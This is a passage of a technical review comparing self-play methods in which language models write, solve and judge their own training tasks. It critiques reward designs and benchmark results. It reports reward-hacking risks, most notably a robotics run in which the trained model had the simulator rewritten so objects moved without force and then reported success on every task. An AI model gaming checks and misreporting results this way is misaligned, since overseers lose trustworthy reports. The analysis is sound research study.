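| Invented question | Quality | Average answer score | Proposer's reward | Enters the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fairly hard (the train) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Clear, easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Unsolvable, and the judge notices | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | No |
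| Unsolvable, but the judge likes the question | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.87 | Yes |

The proposer gets the highest reward for an unsolvable question if the judge approves the question and then rejects every answer. Absolute Zero avoids this by giving no reward for a task that the solver never solves. Multi-Agent Evolve has no such cutoff, so it depends on the judge to recognise a bad question. When the judge does, the filter keeps the question away from the solver, but the proposer still gets as much reward as it would for an easy, valid question.

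### What the judge's reward leaves untrained

In all these cases, the judge gets a reward of 1 if its score is inside the right tags, whether it gives the wrong answer a 2 or a 9. Once all its evaluations are correctly formatted, they all get the same reward, so the judge's role contributes nothing to the update.

The judge still changes, because it shares its parameters with the other two roles. Practice at solving problems might make the judge better at spotting errors, or the judge might become more lenient. Its reward doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. In Zhou's audit of another self-judge, false positives rose while accuracy stayed flat.

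Chen, Wang and colleagues measured benchmark scores but not the accuracy of the training judge. They had reference answers to 967 of the questions, which they used to train a comparison model. They could have checked the judge's scores against those answers before and after training to see whether its false-positive rate changed. One of their sample outputs contains the kind of error the judge needs to catch. Asked how many colours a map of five regions needs, the solver uses four, although three are enough. They do not show the judge's score alongside this answer.

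### Gains with and without seed questions

The smallest version started from 16 questions that the model wrote and the researchers selected. Three other versions started from the 967 questions taken from 14 existing datasets, without their answers. The proposer always altered a question from this pool in one version, never did in another, and did so half the time in the third.

The evaluation covered 22 benchmarks in mathematics, code, reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning. Tests scored the code, and a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model compared the other answers with reference answers. These results are stronger evidence than the preference comparisons on AlpacaEval, because the scores depend on known answers.

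| | 14 benchmarks matching the seed datasets | 8 other benchmarks | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.3% | 41.3% | 55.3% |
| Absolute Zero, 100 steps | 67.1% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 16 self-written questions | 68.4% | 42.5% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the 967 questions with answers | 63.3% | 37.4% | 53.9% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, always altering | 65.1% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
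| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, never altering | 67.5% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, altering half the time | 69.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% |

The best version gained 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the version without outside questions. All versions beat ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers, but this comparison is weak because fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand varied examples made the model worse. Reinforcement learning on the same questions with the true answers would have shown how much the self-judge's mistakes reduced the gains.

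Some of the gain may have little to do with judging. With 16 starting questions, Multi-Agent Evolve raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 78.2% to 92.3%. Absolute Zero, which trains only on code, raised it to 90.9%. Four question-answering benchmarks, including SQuAD, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 16-question version's net gain, and Absolute Zero improved about four-fifths as much on the same four. Training on Python programs is unlikely to teach a model to read passages or recall trivia. More likely, both methods taught it to put a short answer inside the answer tags, since only that text was scored. A control run that rewarded only the format could have tested this.

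The questions in Multi-Agent Evolve covered general knowledge, logic and comprehension, which neither an interpreter nor a proof checker can score. But in the version with 16 questions, scores still fell on six of the 22 benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the score dropped from 34.7% to 29.4%. The system also doesn't extend to open-ended work. The proposer's instructions rule out subjective writing, and the judge's rubric puts very open-ended questions in the lowest band. With less careful prompts, the proposer sometimes wrote only open-ended writing tasks, and the model then got worse on most benchmarks.

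### Removing a role

Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the best version with one component missing each time.

| Version | Average on 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9% |
| No format reward | 59.4% |
| No training of the proposer | 57.9% |
| No training of the solver | 57.8% |
| No training of the judge | 57.2% |
| No task filter | 56.2% |
| Before training | 55.3% |

Multi-Agent Evolve concludes that every role needs training, but its results can be read less favourably. When the solver, the role that answers questions, received no training, the model still gained 2.5 points, more than half of the full improvement. That gain did not come from the judge's scores teaching the solver to answer correctly.

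Removing the judge's training lowered scores by 2.6 points, the largest drop for any role. The judge's only reward is for format, so removing the format reward from the whole system should also remove the judge's training, yet that lowered scores by only 0.4 points. Either the two experiments differed in some other way or scores vary by a couple of points from run to run. The study reports no margins of error, so differences of about two points between the roles are weak evidence that one matters more than another.

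The task filter made the largest difference. Without it, the average on the eight benchmarks outside the seed datasets fell below that of the untrained model. This is the study's best evidence that the judge's scores carry information, though it concerns the judge's ability to recognise bad questions, not wrong answers. Pu and colleagues also found, in Python, that the filter mattered more than the rewards, but their filter was an interpreter rather than the opinion of a 3-billion-parameter model. With the filter in place, the system improved for more than 250 steps, compared with 45 solver steps over R-Zero's first three iterations.

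### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

A year later, Lee, Xu and colleagues at the AI company Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, published *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026). They applied self-judging to a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and to much longer tasks. The tasks are small research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy on historical prices. Each ends in a folder of code, results and a written report. The tasks came from GPT-5.5, not from Qwen.

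The method first searches for a good way to divide each task. A written plan assigns roles to several copies of the model and specifies what each must report. The model carries out the plan, compares the resulting folder with the best one so far, and uses the comparison to revise the plan. It then carries out the best plan 18 times and ranks the 18 folders in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The top 15 runs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, with the plan deleted from the prompt. The fine-tuned model then repeats the cycle.

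This method uses no reinforcement learning, and its tournament discards few runs, so the self-judge does most of its selecting during the search for a plan. This puts less pressure on the judge than training a solver to maximise the judge's score.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three tasks that the fine-tuning had not used. The trained model won 53.9% of the verdicts after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The result after one cycle was mainly due to one robotics task, since the model won fewer than half the verdicts on the other two.

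Much of the early improvement came from the models using teamwork without being told to. The original model could already organise a team, and training mostly made it do so more often. The original delegated work to copies of itself in 1 of 110 runs, and its two successors did so in 48 and 87. When the researchers told both the original model and its first successor to organise a team, the successor's win rate over all 11 tasks fell from 62.4% to 53.5%.

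Results on public benchmarks depended on who did the scoring.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling) | Program | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Program | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Program | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| MLR-Bench (machine-learning research), out of 10 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
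| AstaBench (research projects) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Scores on the program-scored benchmarks changed by less than three points, with some rising and others falling. The larger relative gains came on benchmarks scored by language models, where the trained model's main improvement was finishing more often. On MLR-Bench, it delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, up from 31, and a missing paper counts as zero. The average score of the delivered papers went from 3.07 to 2.88, but the two sets cover different tasks, so this doesn't show that quality fell. The pattern was the same on AstaBench.

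Unlike Multi-Agent Evolve, this study compared the self-judge with an outside standard. The self-judge's agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 73% to 91% and then 93% without any training on grading, so a self-judge can evidently improve as a side effect of learning the task. Having GPT-5.5 only judge plans sped up the search less than having it both judge and revise them, which suggests that the self-judge was not the main obstacle to finding good plans.

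But a judgment can agree with those of strong models and still be wrong. In one robotics run, the first successor's simulated robot failed to push an object and pull a lever. The model had the simulator rewritten so that objects moved straight to their goals without force, then reported success on every type of task. The outside judges preferred this work to the original model's in five of six verdicts.

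## J-Zero, where the judge is trained alongside the solver

The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve changes during training, but nothing rewards it for accurate scores. J-Zero, a system from Google DeepMind and KAIST in South Korea, trains the judge directly. In each round, Chu and colleagues collect pairs of answers and label one as better based on how the model produced each, so the judge learns from comparisons that don't depend on its own scores.

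### The judge as a ceiling

A solver trained with a fixed judge can learn only the distinctions the judge already makes. Suppose that, early in training, five answers to a task score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the last is the best. Much later, five answers to another task score 0.970, 0.971, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.976. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, the top answer gets an advantage of about +1.9 both times. If the judge can't identify the best of the later answers, the small differences in their scores reflect style or chance, yet they affect the solver's training as much as the real differences did earlier.

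This ceiling depends on whether the judge can still rank the solver's answers. The integration experiment with GPT-4o showed that the ceiling is not the same as the judge's own skill at the task.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, also argue that a judge's ability limits the model it trains. They remove the judge and train the solver to prefer answers it wrote with a hint. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) keeps a rubric but trains the model that writes it whenever the solver's scores stay close together.

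The practice of updating a reward model during training predates J-Zero. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes PEBBLE, a 2021 method that rescored an agent's stored experience each time its reward model changed. Preferences in that line of work came from people or from a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for a person. J-Zero has no such teacher, so it needs another way to decide which answer is better.

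### One iteration

The proposer and solver start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Language Self-Play used a smaller model from the same series to score answers. The judge reads a task x and an answer y and outputs a number J(x, y), which σ converts to a score between 0 and 1.

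Each iteration trains the proposer for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8. The first two use GRPO with these rewards:

```
proposer:  max(0, 1 − average score − repetition penalty)
           or −1 − repetition penalty, if the format is wrong
solver:    σ(J(x, y))
```

The average runs over several of the solver's answers to the task. The repetition penalty works as in R-Zero.

Before the penalty, a task whose answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 earns the proposer 0.6, while an impossible task whose answers all score 0.1 earns 0.9. The reward therefore favors impossible tasks, a weakness Multi-Agent Evolve shared. J-Zero doesn't score the quality of tasks and relies on a filter to remove the impossible ones. After training, the proposer writes a larger pool of tasks, and the filter keeps those whose answers have the largest standard deviation in score. It drops the impossible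 task, which has a standard deviation of zero, compared with 0.21 for the first task.

J-Zero justifies this filter, as R-Zero justifies its reward, with theory that links the variance of a task's rewards to how much the solver can learn. But high variance shows only that the judge scores the answers differently. An ambiguous task can pass the filter if some of its answers are written in a style the judge likes.

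### Pairs ordered by how the model wrote them

J-Zero builds equal numbers of pairs in two ways, using tasks it kept out of the solver's training. The self-rewarding loop instead takes its pairs from the judge's highest and lowest scores.

**Solver over proposer.** Both models answer the same task with the same prompt, and the solver's answer is labelled as the better one because the solver was trained to answer tasks, while the proposer was trained only to write them.

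The proposer splits a task into three to five simpler ones, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The label marks the combined answer as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The second method borrows from iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Iterated amplification builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. J-Zero uses the combined answers to train the judge, and they influence the solver only through the judge's later scores. The aim is to show the judge better answers than the solver can yet write unaided, so that the judge can recognise such answers when they appear.

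One sample task is to write a week's itinerary in Paris for a family with two children. The proposer split it into transport from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and layout. Another is to write a character sketch of a secretive 18th-century aristocrat, with parts that include appearance, personality, backstory and, last, tone. Splitting the task seems to suit the itinerary better, since the tone of a sketch depends on every sentence in it.

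The judge trains on both sets of pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard loss for learning from comparisons:

```
L = −E[ log σ( J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻) ) ]
```

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other. The formula has the same form as the DPO loss, with the judge's scores in place of the log-probability ratios. Training therefore changes the judge most on pairs where its scores contradict the label, which helps only if the label is right.

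Neither label uses the judge's score for the pair, but the solver-over-proposer label still depends on the judge indirectly, because the solver came to differ from the proposer by learning to raise that judge's scores. If it did so partly by exploiting a mistake in the judge's scoring, training on the label teaches the judge to prefer the exploit. The decomposed pairs are less prone to this because the same solver supplies the content of both answers.

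### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues showed the pairs from the 4-billion-parameter model's run to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no role in the training, and asked which answer was better. They presented each pair in both orders and left out ties.

In the first iteration, Opus preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs, but this later fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to the tasks becoming so hard that neither model answered them well. The win rate of the decomposed answers rose instead. Splitting a task doesn't help a solver that can't yet do the parts, and these answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration. They won fewer than half until the fourth, then reached 70 to 80%.

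Because the two sets are equally large, only about 54% of the first iteration's labels were right by Opus's standard. Chu and colleagues argue that the judge always has a usable signal, because one set is reliable early and the other late. That is true on average, but for three iterations about half of the training data mostly trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The loop couldn't detect this, because measuring it took an outside model. Delaying the decomposed pairs until they became reliable might have helped, but knowing when to introduce them would also have required an outside check.

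The judge nevertheless improved on RM-Bench, a reward-model test unrelated to these pairs. Its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten iterations, with the largest gain, 3.7 points, on chat. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard comparisons, where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on the easy ones, where the better answer is more elaborate. This pattern is what we would expect if the judge paid less attention to polish, and it is evidence against the worry that decomposed answers simply teach the judge to like longer, more structured text.

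The gain from J-Zero is modest compared with the gain from more outside data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 92.8% for the reward model that J-Zero started from and 96.0% for a version trained on additional preference pairs.

### Ten iterations

The evaluation used eleven verifiable benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check. It also used three open-ended benchmarks, which covered general requests and creative writing, and language models judged the responses. Chu and colleagues reran G-Zero and R-Zero, which rewards answers that match the majority vote, on the same models. The ablations used only the smaller solver.

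| | Qwen3-4B, verifiable | Qwen3-4B, open-ended | Qwen3-8B, verifiable | Qwen3-8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | – | – |
| J-Zero without decomposed pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 | – | – |
| J-Zero without solver-over-proposer pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 | – | – |
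| J-Zero, 3B judge | 52.6 | 22.3 | – | – |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.1 | 19.6 | – | – |

J-Zero had the best averages at both sizes. With the smaller solver, it improved in all ten training iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. About two-thirds of its open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts and stronger opponents, the win rate rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%.

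Freezing the judge lowered the final score by 1.66 points on the verifiable benchmarks and 4.44 on the open-ended ones. The run still achieved 82% of J-Zero's gain on the verifiable benchmarks and 60% on the open-ended ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training the judge. The frozen-judge run also beat R-Zero on both sets of benchmarks.

The two runs stayed close for three iterations before the frozen-judge run levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had improved as far as the fixed judge allowed. But the decomposed pairs also became mostly correct in the fourth iteration, so perhaps training the judge helped little before then because so many of the training labels were wrong. Both explanations could be true, and removing the decomposed pairs did hurt performance more than removing the others.

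The experiment with a smaller judge is harder to reconcile with the idea that the judge's ability limits the solver. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter reward model averages 77.1 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 85.8 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so it should have produced a worse solver. The solver trained with the frozen 3B judge was slightly worse on verifiable tasks, but on open-ended tasks it scored 3.2 points higher than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. That difference is almost three-quarters of the gain from training the 8B judge. Either tests of reward models are a poor guide to how useful a judge is in training, or scores vary considerably between runs. Chu and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons. Training the judge helped at both sizes, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a single comparison would be.

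J-Zero's lead over the other systems also depends on how well the reruns represent them. In the rerun, R-Zero raised the smaller solver's mathematics average by 4.1 points, with a peak at the second iteration. Huang and colleagues had reported a larger gain, with a peak at the third. *G-Zero* reported a gain of 5.2 points on the 2025 AIME competition problems, compared with 0.8 and 1.9 in the reruns, but the models may have been different.

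Each training run stopped once its average score on either set of benchmarks began to fall, and the reported results come from the last checkpoint before the fall. This rule treats the systems alike, but it uses information that a developer wouldn't have on tasks without an outside measure of quality.

### What "zero data" covers

J-Zero's full title describes it as self-evolution "from Zero Data". That is accurate for the loop, which takes in no outside tasks or labels once it starts, but not for the judge, which had already learned from Skywork's 26 million preference pairs.

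People contributed much of what made those pairs useful. In one experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding training pairs selected by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs selected by people raised it by 2.3. Selection by people who checked answers with search engines and other tools raised it further. J-Zero's solver therefore starts with access to a score that reflects a large number of human preferences.

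This probably explains some of J-Zero's success in mathematics. Its proposer is told to make no more than about one in six requests a mathematics or logic problem, yet J-Zero beat R-Zero, which trains only on mathematics, by 2.8 points on the mathematics benchmarks with the smaller solver and 4.1 with the larger. On one test of judges, the Skywork model judged 89.3% of mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting. R-Zero had only the solver's own votes, so a fairer test would give both methods the same reward model.

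The judge is also a different model from the solver. It comes from the Llama family, while the solver is a Qwen model, and it has twice as many parameters as the smaller solver. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that it started as an existing reward model. They suggest using a judge that writes out its verdicts, so that one base model could fill all three roles, but leave this to future work. J-Zero shows that a training loop can improve a judge that is already good, but not whether a model could build one from its own abilities.

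People also chose the kinds of task. The proposer's prompt lists categories such as writing, advice, coding and role-play, and includes sample requests. J-Zero therefore covers more kinds of task than systems that need an interpreter or matching answers, but the proposer didn't find them itself.

Another experiment suggests that much of the gain came from teaching a base model to behave like an assistant. J-Zero added 1.9 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had such training, while the two Qwen base models gained more than 10 points on open-ended tasks. The Llama model also differs from the Qwen models in family and size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

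Language models also scored the open-ended benchmarks. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters judged AlpacaEval and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, and Google's gemma-4-31B-it judged the creative writing. Any preference for Qwen's style should affect all the systems in the table, since they start from the same Qwen models. A more serious concern is that only J-Zero trains its solver to raise a judge's score, and Zhou found that such training can also raise scores from judges in other model families without improving the answers. J-Zero includes no human comparison that could rule this out. The verifiable benchmarks are better evidence, and training the judge added 1.66 points on them.

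### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, or CoNL, train a model to judge without an outside reward model. Their idea is that a good critique should help someone improve an answer. Four copies of one model receive different instructions, for example to be a rigorous formalist or a sceptic, and work through four rounds:

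1. Each copy answers the question.
2. Each copy compares the answers in pairs and writes critiques, without seeing the others' rankings.
3. Each copy revises its answer or defends it against the critiques.
4. Each copy compares the revised answers.

A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons in the second and fourth rounds into scores, V_initial and V_final, for each copy's answer. The reward for a critic is

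```
Σ_k max(0, V_final(k) − V_initial(k))
```

where the sum runs over the copies it critiqued. In one example, a critic spotted a counting error, and the score of the corrected answer rose from 0.43 to 0.71, which earned the critic 0.28. In another, a critic attacked a correct proof. The proof's score went from 0.82 to 0.80, so the critic earned nothing.

Each answer receives V_final as its reward, and each final ranking receives a reward for agreeing with the majority. Initial rankings receive no reward, because otherwise a copy could rank an answer low at first to make the later improvement look larger.

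This reward has a weakness because Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how answers compare with one another. If four useful critiques improve all four answers equally, the scores stay the same and no critic gets a reward. A copy's score can also rise because the others got worse. If several copies criticise the same answer, they all get credit for its improvement, including any whose advice was useless.

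The January version of the study used tasks with known answers, but the training didn't use those answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The comparison system holds the same four-round conversation but rewards each copy for matching the majority answer.

| | Before training | Conversation with majority vote | CoNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath (hard mathematics) | 70.5% | 78.8% | 87.1% |
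| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% |

The gain over the untrained model overstates what training achieved, because the untrained model's scores in the first column come from single answers, while CoNL's come from the top-ranked answer after a full conversation. Majority voting is a fairer comparison. CoNL beat it in nearly all tests across four models, but not on competition programming with Llama-3.1-8B, where CoNL scored 7.0% and majority voting 7.2%. Training also included problems from the benchmarks, without their answers, so these results show that the model got better at questions it had practised, which is weak evidence of wider coverage.

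Removing the critique reward lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on DeepMath to 83.5% and reduced the correlation between the group's ranking and the true correctness of the answers from 0.78 to 0.55. This is direct evidence that rewarding critiques improves judging. Unlike J-Zero's check of its labels, this evidence is based on known answers.

The effect of the critiques themselves is less certain. On DeepMath, revision corrected 82.4% of wrong answers and made 3.1% of right ones wrong. On AIME 2025, the figures were 41.2% and 9.4%. But each copy also sees the others' answers when it revises, so it can fix a mistake by adopting a better answer and ignoring the critique.

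Sui and Hooi acknowledge that their method looks circular, since copies of the model in training decide whether an answer has improved. They reply that the method starts from capable models whose shared opinion already tends to favour better answers, and that a copy can defend a correct answer against a bad critique. Neither reply addresses errors that all the copies share. If the copies all prefer longer answers, a critique that leads to a longer answer will raise the score and earn a reward. J-Zero's decomposed pairs don't depend on this kind of group judgement, though their labels can be wrong for other reasons.

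The ICML 2026 version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* extends the tests to creative writing, health advice and research planning, and reports that CoNL beat other methods that train without labels. Shared preferences are a greater risk on these tasks, and Sui and Hooi warn that agreement among the copies may not reflect quality when the task is subjective.

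## Rewards for open-ended work that avoid a quality score

J-Zero and CoNL extend self-play to writing and advice, but their rewards still depend on a model's judgment of answer quality. Three other systems from 2026 are designed to avoid that judgment or tie it to something the model can look up. In SpyRL, copies of a model guess which of them worked from an incomplete brief. G-Zero measures how much a hint changes the probability of the model's own answer. POP grades answers against criteria that the model draws from a source text, which the solver never sees.

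### SpyRL: finding the writer with the incomplete brief

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, turn ordinary tasks into a version of the party game Who Is the Spy? All five players are copies of one model. A round has four steps:

1. The system picks a brief, such as a story prompt or a long government report, and makes one player the spy at random.
2. Four players receive the whole brief. The spy receives it with one continuous passage masked, which is 20% of the text for summaries and stories and 40% for mathematics.
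3. All five players do the same task.
4. Each player reads the five outputs and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote, or abstains.

The system records who the spy was, so a program can check every vote. A voter gets a reward of 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise.

As writers, the players earn rewards that depend on the votes they receive. If m_s is the number of votes for the spy, m_j the number for informed player j, and m̄ the average for the four informed players, then

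```
spy:                 −β·(m_s − m̄)
informed player j:   (β/4)·(m_s − m̄) − λ·(m_j − m̄)
```

where β and λ are fixed weights. Suppose both are 1, three players vote for the spy and two vote for informed player A. Then m̄ is 0.5, the spy gets −2.5, A gets −0.875 and the other three get +1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero.

The spy has less information and usually does worse, so training compares each reward with a running average for the same role. If spies have been averaging −3, a spy that gets −2.5 has done better than usual. Without this correction, SpyRL lowered Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 37.5%.

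Training also alternates between voting and writing. The model practises voting until it names the spy about 90% of the time and seldom abstains, then practises writing until at least 40% of the votes miss the spy or half the voters abstain. When Wang and colleagues trained both skills at once, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 42.4% to 35.3%.

#### Why catching the spy might improve the writing

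SpyRL is based on the idea that missing information shows in the result. For example, a summary that omits a report's main finding looks as if its writer never read the report. To avoid suspicion, an informed player has to use the whole brief, at least as well as three rivals with the same brief.

For summaries this is close to quality, because a good summary has to be complete. It is further from quality for stories, because a dull story can follow every detail of its prompt, and a writer who has seen only part of the prompt may still write a good story.

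SpyRL instructs voters to look for stories that don't fit the prompt, or that are shallow, poorly constructed or unimaginative. The last three are judgments of quality, so SpyRL still uses a self-judge, even though voters give a name instead of a score.

Only the voters' reward is based on a recorded fact. The writers' reward comes from the votes, and Wang and colleagues label it non-verifiable in a comment in their pseudocode. In the example above, player A had the full brief and still lost reward because two voters were wrong. They may have disliked the style of its writing.

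Checking the votes should still remove some biases. If a voter suspects players who write short stories, and spies write them no more often than anyone else, the bias lowers the voter's reward and training should weaken it. The original self-rewarding loop had no such correction. But a bias can survive if it doesn't make voters worse at finding the spy, for example if they use it only when they have no better clue.

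The study describes masking 20% of each story prompt, but according to the player instructions it prints, the spy received no prompt at all. The difference matters because voters see the full prompt, so they could often catch a spy with no prompt from the subject of its story alone, without judging the writing.

The spy earns more reward by hiding that it hasn't read part of a report, which could teach the model to invent plausible content. One in five training outputs comes from a spy. The study scored summaries by their overlap with a reference summary and by GPT-4o's preference, and neither measure directly tests for invented claims.

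#### What SpyRL gained

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's work to that of the untrained Qwen3-4B. The first row compares the untrained model with itself.

| Training | Summaries, five benchmarks | Stories, WritingPrompts | Mixed writing, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| R-Zero | 51.9% | 48.8% | 46.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.5% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
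| SpyRL | 73.9% | 81.3% | 75.1% |

R-Zero and Absolute Zero need answers that a program can compare or run, so they are weak baselines for writing. A comparison with models trained on rubric scores is more informative. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories 59% of the time over those from a model trained on Qwen3.5-27B's scores, and 49% of the time over those from a model trained on GPT-4o's scores. A 4-billion-parameter model voting on its own work was therefore about as useful a source of reward as GPT-4o with a rubric. However, the rubric runs lasted 50 iterations, half the length of SpyRL's standard run.

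Ten doctoral students also ranked anonymous answers to 400 prompts, and they placed SpyRL's above the untrained model's on 80% of the WritingPrompts items and 85% of the WritingBench items. This is better evidence of quality than J-Zero or Language Self-Play offers, since both relied on language models to judge open-ended answers. Each student assessed a separate set of 40 prompts, so the study didn't measure how much readers agree.

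Some of this gain may come from the training instructions rather than the game. The instructions tell writers to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, and the model may have learned to do this even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A run with the same instructions and no spy would test this, but Wang and colleagues report that comparison only for mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with a spy and to 71.6% without one, so the spy accounted for most of the improvement there.

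The gains carried over only partly to related tasks. A model trained on summaries won 59% of comparisons on creative writing, but one trained on stories won 52% to 56% on summaries, close to the 52% that an untrained model gets against itself. Training on mathematics made writing worse, with a win rate of 41%. SpyRL can supply a reward for any task whose brief can be partly hidden, but each kind of task seems to need its own game.

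Longer training may also improve a model's play at the expense of other abilities. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model to win games with hidden roles and voting. Between steps 180 and 240, the model's win rate rose from 81% to 86% in the games it practised but fell from 54% to 45% in games it had not seen. SpyRL's players do useful work during the game, which should reduce this risk, but its main runs stopped after 100 iterations.

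### G-Zero: learning from a hint

G-Zero has no votes and no judge. The proposer writes a question together with a hint about how to approach it. One example in its instructions asks for a resignation email, and the hint suggests giving specific thanks and keeping the reason for leaving brief. The solver answers the question without the hint, and the system then calculates how likely the solver would have been to write the same answer if it had seen the hint:

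```
δ = (1/T) · Σ_t [ log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t) ]
```

Here q is the question, h is the hint, a_t is token t of the unaided answer, a_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. A positive δ means the hint makes the solver's own answer less likely. The following example uses an invented answer of four tokens.

| Token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Difference in logarithms |
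|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.10 |

The average, δ, is about 0.2. Averaging over tokens keeps the proposer from raising δ just by asking for long answers.

The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in the hint beyond the first 200, because a long hint can shift the probabilities through its length alone. The second is for repetition, as in R-Zero. If the hint in the example has 300 characters and the question is one of four similar ones in a batch of 100, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.04, which leaves a reward of about 0.13. A badly formatted question or hint gets −1 or slightly less.

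#### A change is not always an improvement

Huang and colleagues argue that δ can be large only if the question is hard for the solver and the hint supplies something the solver lacks. When the question is easy, the solver's answer already reflects the hint's content, and an empty hint changes nothing.

But a hint can change an answer without improving it. A hint to reply in French would make almost every word of an English answer less likely, and so would a hint that confidently states a falsehood. The proposer is instructed to give helpful hints, but its reward doesn't measure whether they help. The system can compute δ exactly and without relying on a judge's taste, but δ measures the solver's response to a hint, not the quality of either answer.

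The solver's training assumes that the hint leads to a better answer. The solver answers each question again, with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer. The DPO prompt omits the hint, so the solver learns to write as though it had received one. As with J-Zero's pairs, the label comes from how the model produced the two answers, and nobody checks which is better.

#### Why only half the pairs enter training

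The proposer learns to raise δ, but G-Zero then discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. When the two answers are very different, DPO can satisfy the preference by learning an obvious surface feature, whereas similar answers force it to learn finer distinctions. A very high δ also suggests that the hinted answer is far from anything the solver would write unaided, and training the solver towards it can be unstable. Some of these hints may also have given the answer away.

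A test on Qwen3-8B-Base gives this modest support. The average of seven scores was 33.95% before training. After one round, it was 34.96% with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65% with all of them and 34.04% with the upper half. The differences are small, but they suggest that the pairs with the highest reward for the proposer are the least useful to the solver. We would expect this if a high δ often reflects something other than a helpful hint.

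Pairs with a δ near zero stay in the training set. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs add some noise, because the hint barely affected the answer and the preference may be arbitrary. Other filters remove hinted answers that are more than 2.5 times as long as the unaided ones, repeat themselves or echo the question.

#### Reported gains

| | Qwen3-8B-Base, before | After two rounds | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | After two rounds |
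|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 8.9% | 8.5% | 24.1% | 27.9% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions), average of four scores | 52.8% | 54.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
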